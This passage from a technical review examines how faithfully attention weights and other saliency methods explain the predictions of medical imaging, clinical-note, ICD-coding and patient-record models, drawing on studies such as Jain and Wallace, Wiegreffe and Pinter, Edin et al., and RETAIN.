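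The study covers one dataset and one fairly weak model, so its ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) also favoured Grad-CAM, on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. But *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that on industrial images, Grad-CAM on a vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.492, no better than a random order (0.480), while rollout on the same model did better, at 0.221. On a second industrial dataset, the masking-based method from *RISE* beat rollout.

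### Overlap with an expert's annotation

Many imaging papers compare a saliency map with a radiologist's outline of the lesion. The Pointing Game measures how often the map's brightest pixel lies inside the outline, and Relevance Mass Accuracy is the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the outline. High scores show that the map matches what an expert considers relevant, which is a form of plausibility. They don't show that the map is faithful, because a faithful map of a model that relies on a scanner artefact should score badly.

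In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues showed that an explanation map's overlap with the tumour can improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. They trained networks to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, keeping all of a patient's slices in the same fold. One version used ordinary training, and the other added a penalty, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which encourages the map of a flipped or cropped image to match the flipped or cropped map of the original. Tumour outlines were not used to train either version.

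| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC | Better with CGC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Yes |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Yes |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | No |
| Removal of whole regions (IROF) | 0.57 | 0.57 | No change |

Classification accuracy was similar, at 93.63% and 94.87%. Overlap clearly improved, but the other measures did not improve consistently. The insertion and deletion areas differ by no more than about one standard deviation between folds, so the results don't show that the CGC maps are less faithful. The maps also come from different networks, which complicates the comparison. If one network's confidence falls more slowly whatever is removed, its deletion area will be larger even if its map is equally good.

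This dataset shows why overlap can mislead. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in these images can be predicted from areas outside the tumour, partly because of how the dataset's creators selected the slices. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but less than 6% of the saliency fell inside the tumour. The overlap score can't distinguish poor maps from maps that correctly show the networks using something other than the tumour.

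### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. ROAR computes a map of pixel importance for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels (say 50%) with the average colour, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network is less accurate than one trained after random removal, the maps have identified informative pixels. On three collections of photographs, basic methods such as integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Only two methods clearly did better, and both combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

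Retraining solves one problem, but it tests a new network rather than the one that produced the map. Suppose a model predicts kidney failure from creatinine and ignores urea, which carries much the same information. A new model trained without creatinine can learn to use urea and be just as accurate, even though creatinine drove every prediction of the old one. Retraining therefore measures how useful an input is to a new model. The same limit applies to the EEG study of gates by Deshmukh and colleagues.

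Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried to deal with such redundancy using Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, computes new attributions with the retrained model, masks the next 10% and so on. Once creatinine is masked, a faithful attribution should point to urea, which is then masked too. On hospital notes labelled for diabetes, input gradients beat random removal only in this recursive version. Madsen and colleagues state that their test can evaluate an architecture but not a particular trained model, whereas a hospital usually needs to know about the model it has installed.

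The pattern of removed inputs can also reveal the class, as it did in the masks that Jethani and colleagues studied. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical task of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right. If the map is good, the test removes the object and leaves a hole on that side, so the retrained network can infer the class from the hole. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Their test, ROAD, reduces this leakage by filling the holes with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels plus some noise. It also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

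The shape of the mask affects the scores in both tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred existing saliency maps without using the image or the model. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Removing a solid block destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random block covering half the image left 28% accuracy after retraining, compared with 71% for the same number of random pixels. A coarse map such as Grad-CAM's may score better for this reason alone.

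### Replacing learned weights with uniform ones

Researchers can test attention weights without altering the input by giving each of the n items a weight of 1/n and checking how much accuracy the model loses. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with these fixed weights as a preliminary check, arguing in *Attention is not not Explanation* that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but barely changed on news articles.

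The effect of replacing attention weights with uniform ones depends on when the replacement happens. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, found that a classifier of film reviews lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy when its weights were uniform from the start of training, but 6.3 points when they were made uniform only after training. A network trained with uniform weights can adapt its other parameters, so the small loss shows that the task hardly requires learned weights. The larger loss shows that the finished model did use them, although it may partly reflect averages unlike those its output layer was trained on. On a task that compares two sentences, uniform weights lowered accuracy by about 42 points in both cases.

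Learned attention weights can contribute little to a network's performance. In *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026) retrained two attention networks with uniform weights on three EEG datasets, and the mean scores changed by at most 0.36 points. The learned weights were already almost uniform. For one network with three items per input, the reported entropy implies that a typical weight differs from one third by only about 0.1 percentage points. A heat map with colours scaled from the smallest weight to the largest would still show a strong contrast. Wang, Lyu and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't prove the learned and uniform versions equivalent, since the confidence intervals also allow differences of around one point.

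If a model is as accurate with uniform attention weights as with learned ones, there is little reason to present the learned weights as an explanation of its performance. A loss of accuracy shows that the weights matter as a set, but not that the word with the largest weight decided any particular patient's prediction. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change.

### Repeating training with new random seeds

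A random seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Training the same network with several seeds shows how much the attention weights depend on chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter used eight seeds to judge whether the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace fell outside normal variation. On short film reviews, the weights were similar from seed to seed. On the diabetes notes, the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely, which made the alternative weights less unusual. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also singles out the diabetes notes for very unstable attention.

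Weights can be faithful even if they change between training runs. When two runs rank duplicate entries in opposite orders, each set of weights can still exactly match the entries' contributions in its own model. The instability is a reason not to treat a weight as a fact about the disease, because an equally accurate model would have highlighted something else. Weights can also be stable across runs but unfaithful, for instance if every run stores the meaning of the note in its last full stop.

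### Which claim each test supports

| Test | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Agreement with another attribution | Two methods rank the inputs similarly |
| Deletion and insertion | This model's output depends on the highlighted inputs, under the chosen way of masking |
| Overlap with an expert's annotation | The map is plausible to an expert |
| Removal and retraining | A new model of the same design can't fully replace the information in the highlighted inputs |
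| Uniform weights during training | The architecture needs learned weights to reach its accuracy |
| Uniform weights in a finished model | This model's predictions depend on its weights as a set |
| New random seeds | Training leads to similar weights each time |

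## Do attention weights explain predictions made from clinical notes?

The 2019 dispute over attention was partly about hospital text. Jain and Wallace took two of their datasets from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Both contain discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves. In the diabetes task, a network predicts whether a summary has the billing code for diabetes, and about 20% of the test summaries have it. In the anaemia task, all the patients have anaemia, and the network classifies it as acute or chronic.

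The main network in these experiments was a small LSTM, a recurrent network that read each text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer to pool the word vectors. Newer systems for clinical text mostly use transformers, so the 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest, but several of the problems they exposed have also appeared in the newer models.

### Correlation with gradients

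Jain and Wallace first compared the ranking of words by attention weight with two post-hoc rankings, one from gradients and one from deleting each word in turn. The table gives the mean Kendall correlations.

| Task and class | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, deletion | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
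| Chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.38 means that two rankings put 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to about 90%.

The averaging model's higher correlations between attention weights and gradients are partly a product of the method. Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient from passing through the attention layer, which leaves out a word's effect on the weights. Because the averaging model encodes each word separately, a word's gradient is then its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on that word. In the LSTM, changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it, and the correlation is lower.

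In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed most of the paper but found this part convincing. It is still fairly weak evidence against attention, because post-hoc methods often disagree with one another too.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace's other experiments changed only the attention weights of a trained network. In the permutation test, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Across their datasets, they found many texts where shuffling changed the output little even though one word had a large weight.

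They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the learned ones while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the learned weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both.

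The results differed for summaries of patients with diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions a lot, and the search found only alternative weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes with high precision, so the predicted probability drops when those words lose attention weight.

An example shows why the two classes would differ. Suppose the word "diabetic" has an output score of 6 and a weight of 0.7, and every other word in the summary has a score of −2. The logit is 3.6, which gives a probability of 97%. Shuffling the weights almost certainly moves the 0.7 to another word, and the logit falls to about −2, or 12%. In a summary that doesn't contain "diabetic", all the scores are −2, so any weights give 12%. No single word shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so a heat map may have little to show in negative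 cases.

Jain and Wallace call the diabetes-positive class an exception to the rule. This exception matters to hospitals because a positive finding is what a clinician or billing clerk would most want to check against the text. But it is only one class in one dataset, and it depends on the notes containing a few words that unmistakably indicate the diagnosis.

### Predicting outcomes from notes

The summary usually names a diagnosis but not a future event, so the decisive words may be harder to identify when predicting a future event. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on future events. They used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days and death within a year, and also to recognise 25 acute conditions ("phenotyping"). They used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General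 Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

They also replaced the learned weights with weights from a much simpler model. They fitted a logistic regression to the words of the notes, took the absolute value of each word's coefficient and passed these values through a softmax. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each version.

| Task | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with learned weights | Regression weights swapped in after training | Regression weights from the start |
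|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Phenotyping | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention improved the LSTM by 0.08 to 0.13, but only to about the level of the logistic regression. The regression weights often differed considerably from the learned attention weights and worked nearly as well. Correlations between attention and gradients were again modest, from 0.24 to 0.49. In most notes, Jain and colleagues could change the attention weights without changing the prediction. They conclude that treating the weights as explanations is unwarranted.

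The swap does more harm than the table suggests. Swapping in the new weights after training lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to errors on rare outcomes, from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping. The regression weights are also a sensible choice, since they favour words that predict the outcome by themselves. Their success shows that more than one reasonable heat map fits these tasks, a weaker finding than if arbitrary weights had worked.

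### "Existence does not entail exclusivity"

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main theoretical objection is that attention weights provide one explanation of a prediction, and no one has claimed that it is the only one. Finding a second set of weights that gives the same output therefore doesn't show, they argue, that the first set is wrong. They add that such sets are to be expected in a binary classifier, which reduces the vectors of a whole text to a single number.

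In attention pooling, new weights keep the logit at L if Σaᵢ = 1 and Σaᵢsᵢ = L. Unless all the output scores are equal, the weights of n words can therefore vary in n − 2 independent directions, as long as they stay positive. For a summary of 1,858 words, the average in the diabetes task, that is 1,856 directions. The earlier record with three entries has one. Its weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gave a logit of 0.57. Weights of 0.10, 0.365 and 0.535 give the same logit, but the normal heart scan is now shown in the darkest red.

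The original prediction nonetheless came from the original weights, and with those weights the heart failure admission contributed 0.60 to the logit. That remains true even though other weights give the same prediction. But the other weights do rule out the stronger claim that the model predicted a risk of 64% because it concentrated on the check-up, and would have predicted a different risk if it had concentrated on something else.

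Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to the way Jain and Wallace made the alternative weights, separately for each text and without the layer that normally computes them. The parameters of that layer have to serve every text at once, so a real network might never produce such weights. They argue that a fair rival is a complete model, trained to make the same predictions with different weights. They built one by minimising

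(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights)

summed over the training texts, where a larger λ pushes the weights further from those of the original model.

For both hospital tasks, another network can match the original's performance with different attention weights. On diabetes, one reached an F1 score of 0.775, the same as the original, with a mean divergence of 0.41 between the two sets of weights. On anaemia, another scored 0.942, against 0.938 for the original, with a divergence of 0.48. Two networks with similar scores can therefore highlight quite different words in the same summaries. But scores fell at larger divergences, to 0.690 on diabetes at 0.65 and to 0.895 on anaemia at 0.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that these results should worry anyone who hopes to find one true explanation in attention weights.

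### Learned weights as guides for another model

If learned weights were arbitrary, they should be useless to a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a small network that processes each word separately, without context. They fixed its attention weights in advance, trained it on the same task and measured its F1 score. The table includes their results on film reviews for comparison.

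| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

On all three tasks, the small network scored higher with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. The LSTM's weights had the largest advantage over uniform weights on diabetes, where uniform weights scored 0.404, not far above the 0.33 that a program would get by calling every patient diabetic. This fits the idea that a few words decide the diabetes cases and that the LSTM gives those words high weights. Results from the LSTM itself also support this idea. When it used uniform weights, its score fell more on the diabetes notes than on any of the other five datasets. The second largest drop was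 on anaemia, from 0.938 to 0.899.

Wiegreffe and Pinter take the low scores in the bottom row as a sign that adversarial weights lack something learned weights have. The film reviews support this better than the hospital data do, because the adversarial model for film reviews was accurate (0.905) and its weights were still a poor guide. The adversarial model for diabetes had dropped to a score of 0.690, so its weights came from a worse model. The one for anaemia kept its accuracy, at 0.938, but its weights were as good a guide as the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result to the large share of chronic cases and a handful of indicative words that are hard to replace, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the originals. But the divergence was still 0.58 out of a possible 0.69, so this probably isn't the whole reason.

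The test also doesn't fully isolate the importance of words. The LSTM reads the whole summary before it sets the weights, so the pattern of weights could pass the LSTM's prediction on to a second model, as the masks studied by Jethani and colleagues did. And even if the weights help the second model find informative words, they may not describe how the LSTM used those words.

Jain and Wallace's conclusion holds in a narrower form. For recurrent networks on clinical notes, a heat map of attention weights doesn't show what the prediction would have been under other weights, and an equally accurate model may give a different map for the same task. But the learned weights aren't arbitrary, at least for diabetes, where shuffling them changed the positive predictions and the weights were useful to another network.

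### Erased weights and hidden inputs

Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weights of trained text classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the decision changed. Removing larger weights tended to have larger effects, but gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects better than the size of the weights did. This test is closer to what a clinician wants to know than a search for alternative weights, because it removes the items the heat map marks as important.

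Pruthi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can hide an input from the attention heat map while the model still uses it. They chose words that a model should not use, such as words that reveal a person's gender, and added a training penalty on the attention weights of those words. The weights shrank, but the models kept using the words and lost little accuracy. This is possible because the encoder mixes information from each word into the representations of other words. A hospital therefore couldn't use a low attention weight on "uninsured" as proof that a triage model ignores insurance status.

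### Automated diagnosis coding

Most recent tests of attention on clinical text concern diagnosis coding. Hospitals describe every stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use for billing and statistics. Professional coders may have to read thousands of words and choose from more than 140,000 codes (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*). A program can suggest codes, but a coder who reviews a suggestion still has to find the passage that supports it. Highlighted words are meant to make that search faster.

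The diabetes task is a version of this problem with a single code. With many codes, the usual design is label attention, which computes a separate set of weights for each code. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, describe three well-known models of this type: CAML, which has a convolutional encoder, LAAT, which has a recurrent one, and PLM-ICD, which has a transformer. For code l and word j, LAAT and PLM-ICD compute

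aⱼₗ = softmaxⱼ(uₗᵀ tanh(Whⱼ)), pₗ = σ(zₗ · Σⱼ aⱼₗhⱼ)

Here uₗ and zₗ are vectors learned for the code, and pₗ is its predicted probability. CAML leaves out W and the tanh. Both versions are ordinary attention pooling with a different query for each code, so one summary yields a separate heat map for each code, such as pneumonia or hypertension. In PLM-ICD the vectors hⱼ come from a transformer that has already mixed information from different words over many layers.

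A medical coder mainly needs plausible highlights, which show that the patient had the condition, but a developer or auditor needs faithful ones, which show why the model suggested the code.

### Weights on punctuation

Edin and colleagues compared attention with several post-hoc methods on a modified PLM-ICD, which they trained with ten random seeds. They used MDACE, a set of 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III in which professional coders marked the passages that justify each code. One measure was plausibility, the overlap between a method's top-ranked tokens and the marked passages. Attention had a mean F1 score of 36.6%, compared with 31.6% for the gradient multiplied by the input and 31.9% for integrated gradients. But its scores varied about three times as much across seeds as those of the gradient methods.

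In some runs, many of the largest attention weights fell on tokens without letters or digits, such as asterisks and line breaks. These made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of those in the marked passages. The more such tokens a run had among its top five, the less the prediction changed when the top-ranked tokens were removed. This correlation across runs was stronger than −0.8 for attention and zero for the gradient multiplied by the input.

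Edin and colleagues suspect that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text in these tokens and that the attention layer collects it from them. Training does not penalise the network for where it stores the information, so the location can change with the random seed. They did not prove this, but it is the same mechanism as in the note whose meaning ends up in its last full stop.

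Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, examined what such vectors encode. In their example, label attention highlights the word "and" for the code for a postoperative wound infection. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and found that the vector of "and" contained a feature related to wounds that fail to heal. They then took common words such as "and" that had high attention weights for a code and checked whether that code was among the ten most closely tied to one of the word's strong features. This was true in 91% of cases, compared with 37% for a random encoder. Removing the vectors of the highlighted tokens lowered the top code's probability by 0.83 on average, so the model did depend on them.

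This partly restores the case for the weights, because a highlighted "and" isn't necessarily an error, but it doesn't help a coder who sees only the word. The features are also approximate, since the autoencoder reconstructs the vectors imperfectly and may miss some of what they contain.

Edin and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy called AttInGrad, which multiplies each token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times its input. A token then scores highly only if both values are high. AttInGrad's overlap with the coders' passages was 41.5%, and it was more faithful than attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Setting all punctuation scores to zero raised attention's overlap from 36.5% to 40.2%, so most of AttInGrad's gain in overlap probably comes from removing punctuation. AttInGrad did better than the gradient methods on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on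 sufficiency.

An alternative is to train the attention weights to match the coders' annotations. This raised the overlap for attention from 36.6% to 42.2%, but the overlap for the gradient method barely changed, from 31.6% to 32.0%. If the model had learned to rely on the annotated passages, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues therefore think that the extra training mainly corrected the attention weights and changed the model's reasoning little.

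### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues tested the faithfulness of attention in CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD by keeping or deleting the tokens with the largest weights. When PLM-ICD received only the top 200 tokens, 11 to 16% of the text, the precision of its first few suggestions fell by 10% on a task with 50 codes and by 25% on the full set of codes. These tokens therefore held most of the information the model needed. Deleting the top tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than LAAT, and less than CAML on the older ICD-9 data. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained transformer can recover the information from the remaining text. This is plausible because discharge summaries are repetitive, but it means that the top tokens were often sufficient for a code without being necessary.

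The same weights matched human evidence poorly. Li and colleagues had medical professionals mark the evidence for each code in 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The highest overlap between the marked evidence and the top 200 tokens was 8.8%, for PLM-ICD. The cut-off probably explains part of the low overlap. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, so if each code's list runs to 200 tokens, even a list containing all 13 would score only about 12%. Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off that scored best on separate data, which may be one reason attention looks so much better in their study.

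Li and colleagues also gave a language model, Gemini 2 Flash, a summary and a code and asked for the supporting passages. It did far better, with an overlap of 37.3%. This result is useful for coders, but the passages don't explain PLM-ICD's prediction, because Gemini had no part in the prediction and no access to how PLM-ICD made it. When PLM-ICD's attention weights were trained on the passages Gemini chose, its overlap rose by only about one percentage point, and its coding accuracy stayed much the same.

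Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, applied AttInGrad to the models that Edin and colleagues had trained. They counted how often the highlighted words included at least one token that the coders had marked, and for the best model this happened in roughly 80% of cases. This is compatible with the 8.8%, since one correct word is enough for a match here. The best model predicted only 374 of the 586 pairs of codes and evidence in the test, so many of the scored highlights were for codes it had not predicted, and some of these evidently still matched the coders' evidence.

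Beckh and colleagues also found that the highlighted words included drug names, such as "acyclovir" next to "shingles", and that "anxiety" was highlighted for a depressive disorder. They doubt that a drug should count as evidence, since doctors use many drugs for several conditions and may have started the treatment only after the diagnosis. That rule is reasonable for a coder, but "acyclovir" may still correctly explain the model's prediction, because patients with shingles often receive it and a network would learn the association. Removing drug names from the display would make the explanation more acceptable but could make it less faithful to the model.

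For some codes there may be nothing suitable to highlight. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes a system that searches MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for passages that support their assigned codes. It found support for 78.2% of the codes and none for 20.6%. The search may have missed some evidence, and other evidence may be elsewhere in the record. Label attention can't return an empty result, so it would highlight some words even for a code with no support in the text.

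## Do attention weights explain predictions made from records over time?

Apart from free text, a patient's record is a series of visits with coded diagnoses, drugs and procedures or, in intensive care, a series of measurements. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) introduced an influential attention model for such data, intended to be as accurate as a recurrent network, with explanations as easy to read as those of a logistic regression. *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* (2020) calls RETAIN the first work that can interpret why a model makes particular predictions, and credits its two attention modules with detecting influential visits and significant codes. RETAIN offers a better explanation than a heat map of its attention weights, but it does so through a formula in which the attention weight is only one factor.

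### How RETAIN makes a prediction

RETAIN, short for "reverse time attention", represents each visit j by a list xⱼ of zeros and ones that shows which codes the visit contains. The calculation has five steps. First, the model turns the list into a vector vⱼ by adding up one learned vector eₖ for each code k in the visit. Second, a recurrent network reads the visits from the latest back to the earliest, and a softmax turns its scores into visit weights aⱼ, which sum to 1. Third, another recurrent network, also reading backwards, uses the tanh function to compute a vector bⱼ for each visit, with entries between −1 and 1. Fourth, the model adds up the visits:

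c = Σ aⱼ(bⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Fifth, it converts the sum into a probability, ŷ = σ(w·c + d), where w and d are learned.

Choi and colleagues call the entries of bⱼ variable-level attention weights. Each entry scales a coordinate of vⱼ that all the codes in the visit share, so it doesn't correspond to a medical variable. The entries work more like gates than attention weights, except that they can be negative. The heart failure model has 128 such coordinates, and a clinician could learn little from looking at them.

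In most attention models for text, a recurrent network encodes the items and a simpler network sets the weights. RETAIN reverses these roles. It encodes each visit by summing over its codes, so vⱼ contains information only from visit j. The recurrent networks, which take account of order and context, affect only the weights aⱼ and bⱼ.

### The contribution formula

Everything between the weights and the final sigmoid is linear, so the logit splits into one contribution for each code in each visit:

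ωⱼₖ = aⱼ × [w·(bⱼ ⊙ eₖ)] × xⱼₖ

The formula multiplies together the visit weight, the code's embedding (scaled by bⱼ and the output weights w), and the input value. The contributions and the constant d add up exactly to the logit. These contributions are RETAIN's version of the "weight × score" column for the record with three entries.

Suppose the latest visit has a weight of 0.6 and two codes, heart valve disease and a skin disorder. For simplicity, let the vectors have two coordinates, with b = (0.9, −0.5), w = (2, 1), e = (1.5, 0.2) for valve disease and e = (0.1, 0.4) for the skin disorder. Valve disease then contributes 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56 to the logit and the skin disorder contributes 0.6 × (−0.02) ≈ −0.01, but a heat map of the visit weights would show both in the same colour.

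The visit weight alone doesn't reliably show which visit is influential, because a visit can have a large aⱼ and still contribute almost nothing if its codes have little effect after scaling. Choi and colleagues acknowledge only a narrower limit, that the weight shows which visit is influential "but not why". Adding up the contributions of a visit's codes would measure its influence better.

In the anonymous reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one reviewer noted that the model can trade scale between aⱼ and bⱼ. In the example, raising the visit weight to 0.9 and changing b to (0.6, −0.33) gives the same two contributions as before. The weights of the other visits would then have to fall from a total of 0.4 to 0.1, and their b entries would have to become four times as large. Since tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, this is possible only if those entries were smaller than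 0.25 in size. This limits the model's freedom, but quite different visit weights can still give the same contributions and the same prediction.

The formula holds aⱼ and bⱼ fixed, although both depend on the codes. A code in the latest visit can change the weights of every visit, because the recurrent networks process that visit first. A code's contribution therefore doesn't show what the model would have predicted without it.

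Choi and colleagues' case study illustrates this. They chose a patient who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally heart failure. The model gave a risk of 24.7%, and the skin codes contributed little. When they added two kinds of heart drug to the later visits, the risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, but the positive contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat in the last visit also shrank, so part of the drugs' effect was attributed to the diagnoses. When they fed the original visits to the model in reverse order, the risk was 9.0%. The codes and their embeddings were the same in both orders, so the whole difference came from aⱼ and bⱼ.

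They suggest that the drug result shows how proper medication can reduce the risk of heart failure. But editing a record shows only how the model responds, and the model learned from patients whose doctors had chosen their drugs for a reason.

### The evidence for RETAIN

Choi and colleagues used records from Sutter Health, an American health system, to compare 3,884 patients who developed heart failure with 28,903 who did not. The models used the 18 months of records before the diagnosis. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.871, compared with 0.790 for logistic regression. A version of RETAIN with visit weights but no bⱼ scored 0.872, so the extra vector, which was included for the explanation, did not improve accuracy.

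The reviewers objected to these comparisons because the logistic regression received only counts of each code, without their timing, which made it a weak baseline. They also objected that the 18-month window ends at the diagnosis, a date that a hospital wouldn't know for a new patient.

They also complained that the paper demonstrated interpretability on only one patient, and one asked whether anyone had tested if people found the predictions easier to interpret. The case for RETAIN's explanation therefore rests mainly on its mathematics. Given the model's weights, the contributions show exactly how the codes produced the logit, but they don't explain why the model assigned those weights.

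Descriptions of RETAIN often leave out the formula. A 2026 review, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, states that attention in such models highlights earlier diagnoses, laboratory trends or chemotherapy cycles "driving a prediction", but adds that the reliability of attention weights as explanations is debated.

### A thousand models with different starting points

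An exact explanation of one trained model may still change when the model is retrained. To study this, Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, trained 1,000 versions of an LSTM with attention on clinical time series with many variables. The versions had the same design but different random starting parameters. One task was to predict death, and the other was to classify patients by the severity of their condition.

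For each patient, Yadav and Subbian compared the attention weights from the 1,000 versions, partly by inspecting the distributions visually. They found that the versions were significantly inconsistent in which feature-time pairs they focused on, such as heart rate in the sixth hour. They concluded that attention is unreliable for interpreting clinical decisions based on this kind of data.

This is good evidence of instability. If a hospital retrained such a model on the same data, a patient's heat map could highlight something else, and nobody would have grounds to prefer either map.

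Yadav and Subbian also say the inconsistency calls faithfulness into question, but the evidence for this is weaker because two models can give weight to different readings, as with duplicate entries in a record, and each map can still be faithful to its own model.

With 48 variables over ten hours, a time series has 480 feature-time pairs, and many are near-duplicates, such as a heart rate of 118 at one o'clock and 119 at two. If researchers added up the weights over adjacent hours and closely related measurements before comparing models, they could see how much of the disagreement comes from this duplication. Some differences in the weights would also be legitimate if the models predicted different risks for the same patient.

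The weights would also vary between runs if they hardly affected the output, because training would barely constrain their values. In that case the maps would be unfaithful as well as unstable. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the weights or the inputs within each model and measuring the effect.

Replacing attention with a post-hoc method doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another paper, *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) report that methods based on gradients, occlusion and permutation (shuffling an input's values) often work poorly for critical-care predictions too. One difficulty is that the target changes over time, so a reading that matters for the risk at noon may not matter for the risk at midnight.

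### Weights that miss blood glucose

A Korean study found similar instability and also showed that stable weights can be uninformative, though it used a single survey per person rather than records over time. In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained four attention models to recognise diabetes in 33,065 participants of a national health survey. They kept fasting blood glucose, a very strong indicator of diabetes, among the 128 input variables to see whether it would receive a high attention weight.

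All four models were accurate, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.948 to 0.976, but none had fasting glucose among its six largest average weights. The amount of walking was in every model's top six. Other variables in the top six included influenza vaccination, home ownership and whether the person received a basic living allowance.

Kim and colleagues trained each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the participants each time, and correlated the resulting attention weights. For the two models with ordinary attention, the average correlations were 0.01 and 0.1, even though any two training runs used mostly the same people. The other two models drew their weights from learned normal distributions, to allow for uncertainty, and their correlations were 0.99 and 0.66.

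The weights behind these higher figures were nearly equal. Kim and colleagues measured how concentrated the weights were with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared weights. It averaged 0.01 in both models, close to the 0.008 that 128 equal weights would give. They explain that a penalty used in training kept the values small and even. The maps therefore agreed with one another largely because the weights differed little between variables.

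Kim and colleagues also compared the weights with conventional effect sizes, which measure how strongly each variable on its own is related to diabetes. They found no association between the two in a regression, and they advise against relying on attention to assess the importance of variables in clinical settings.

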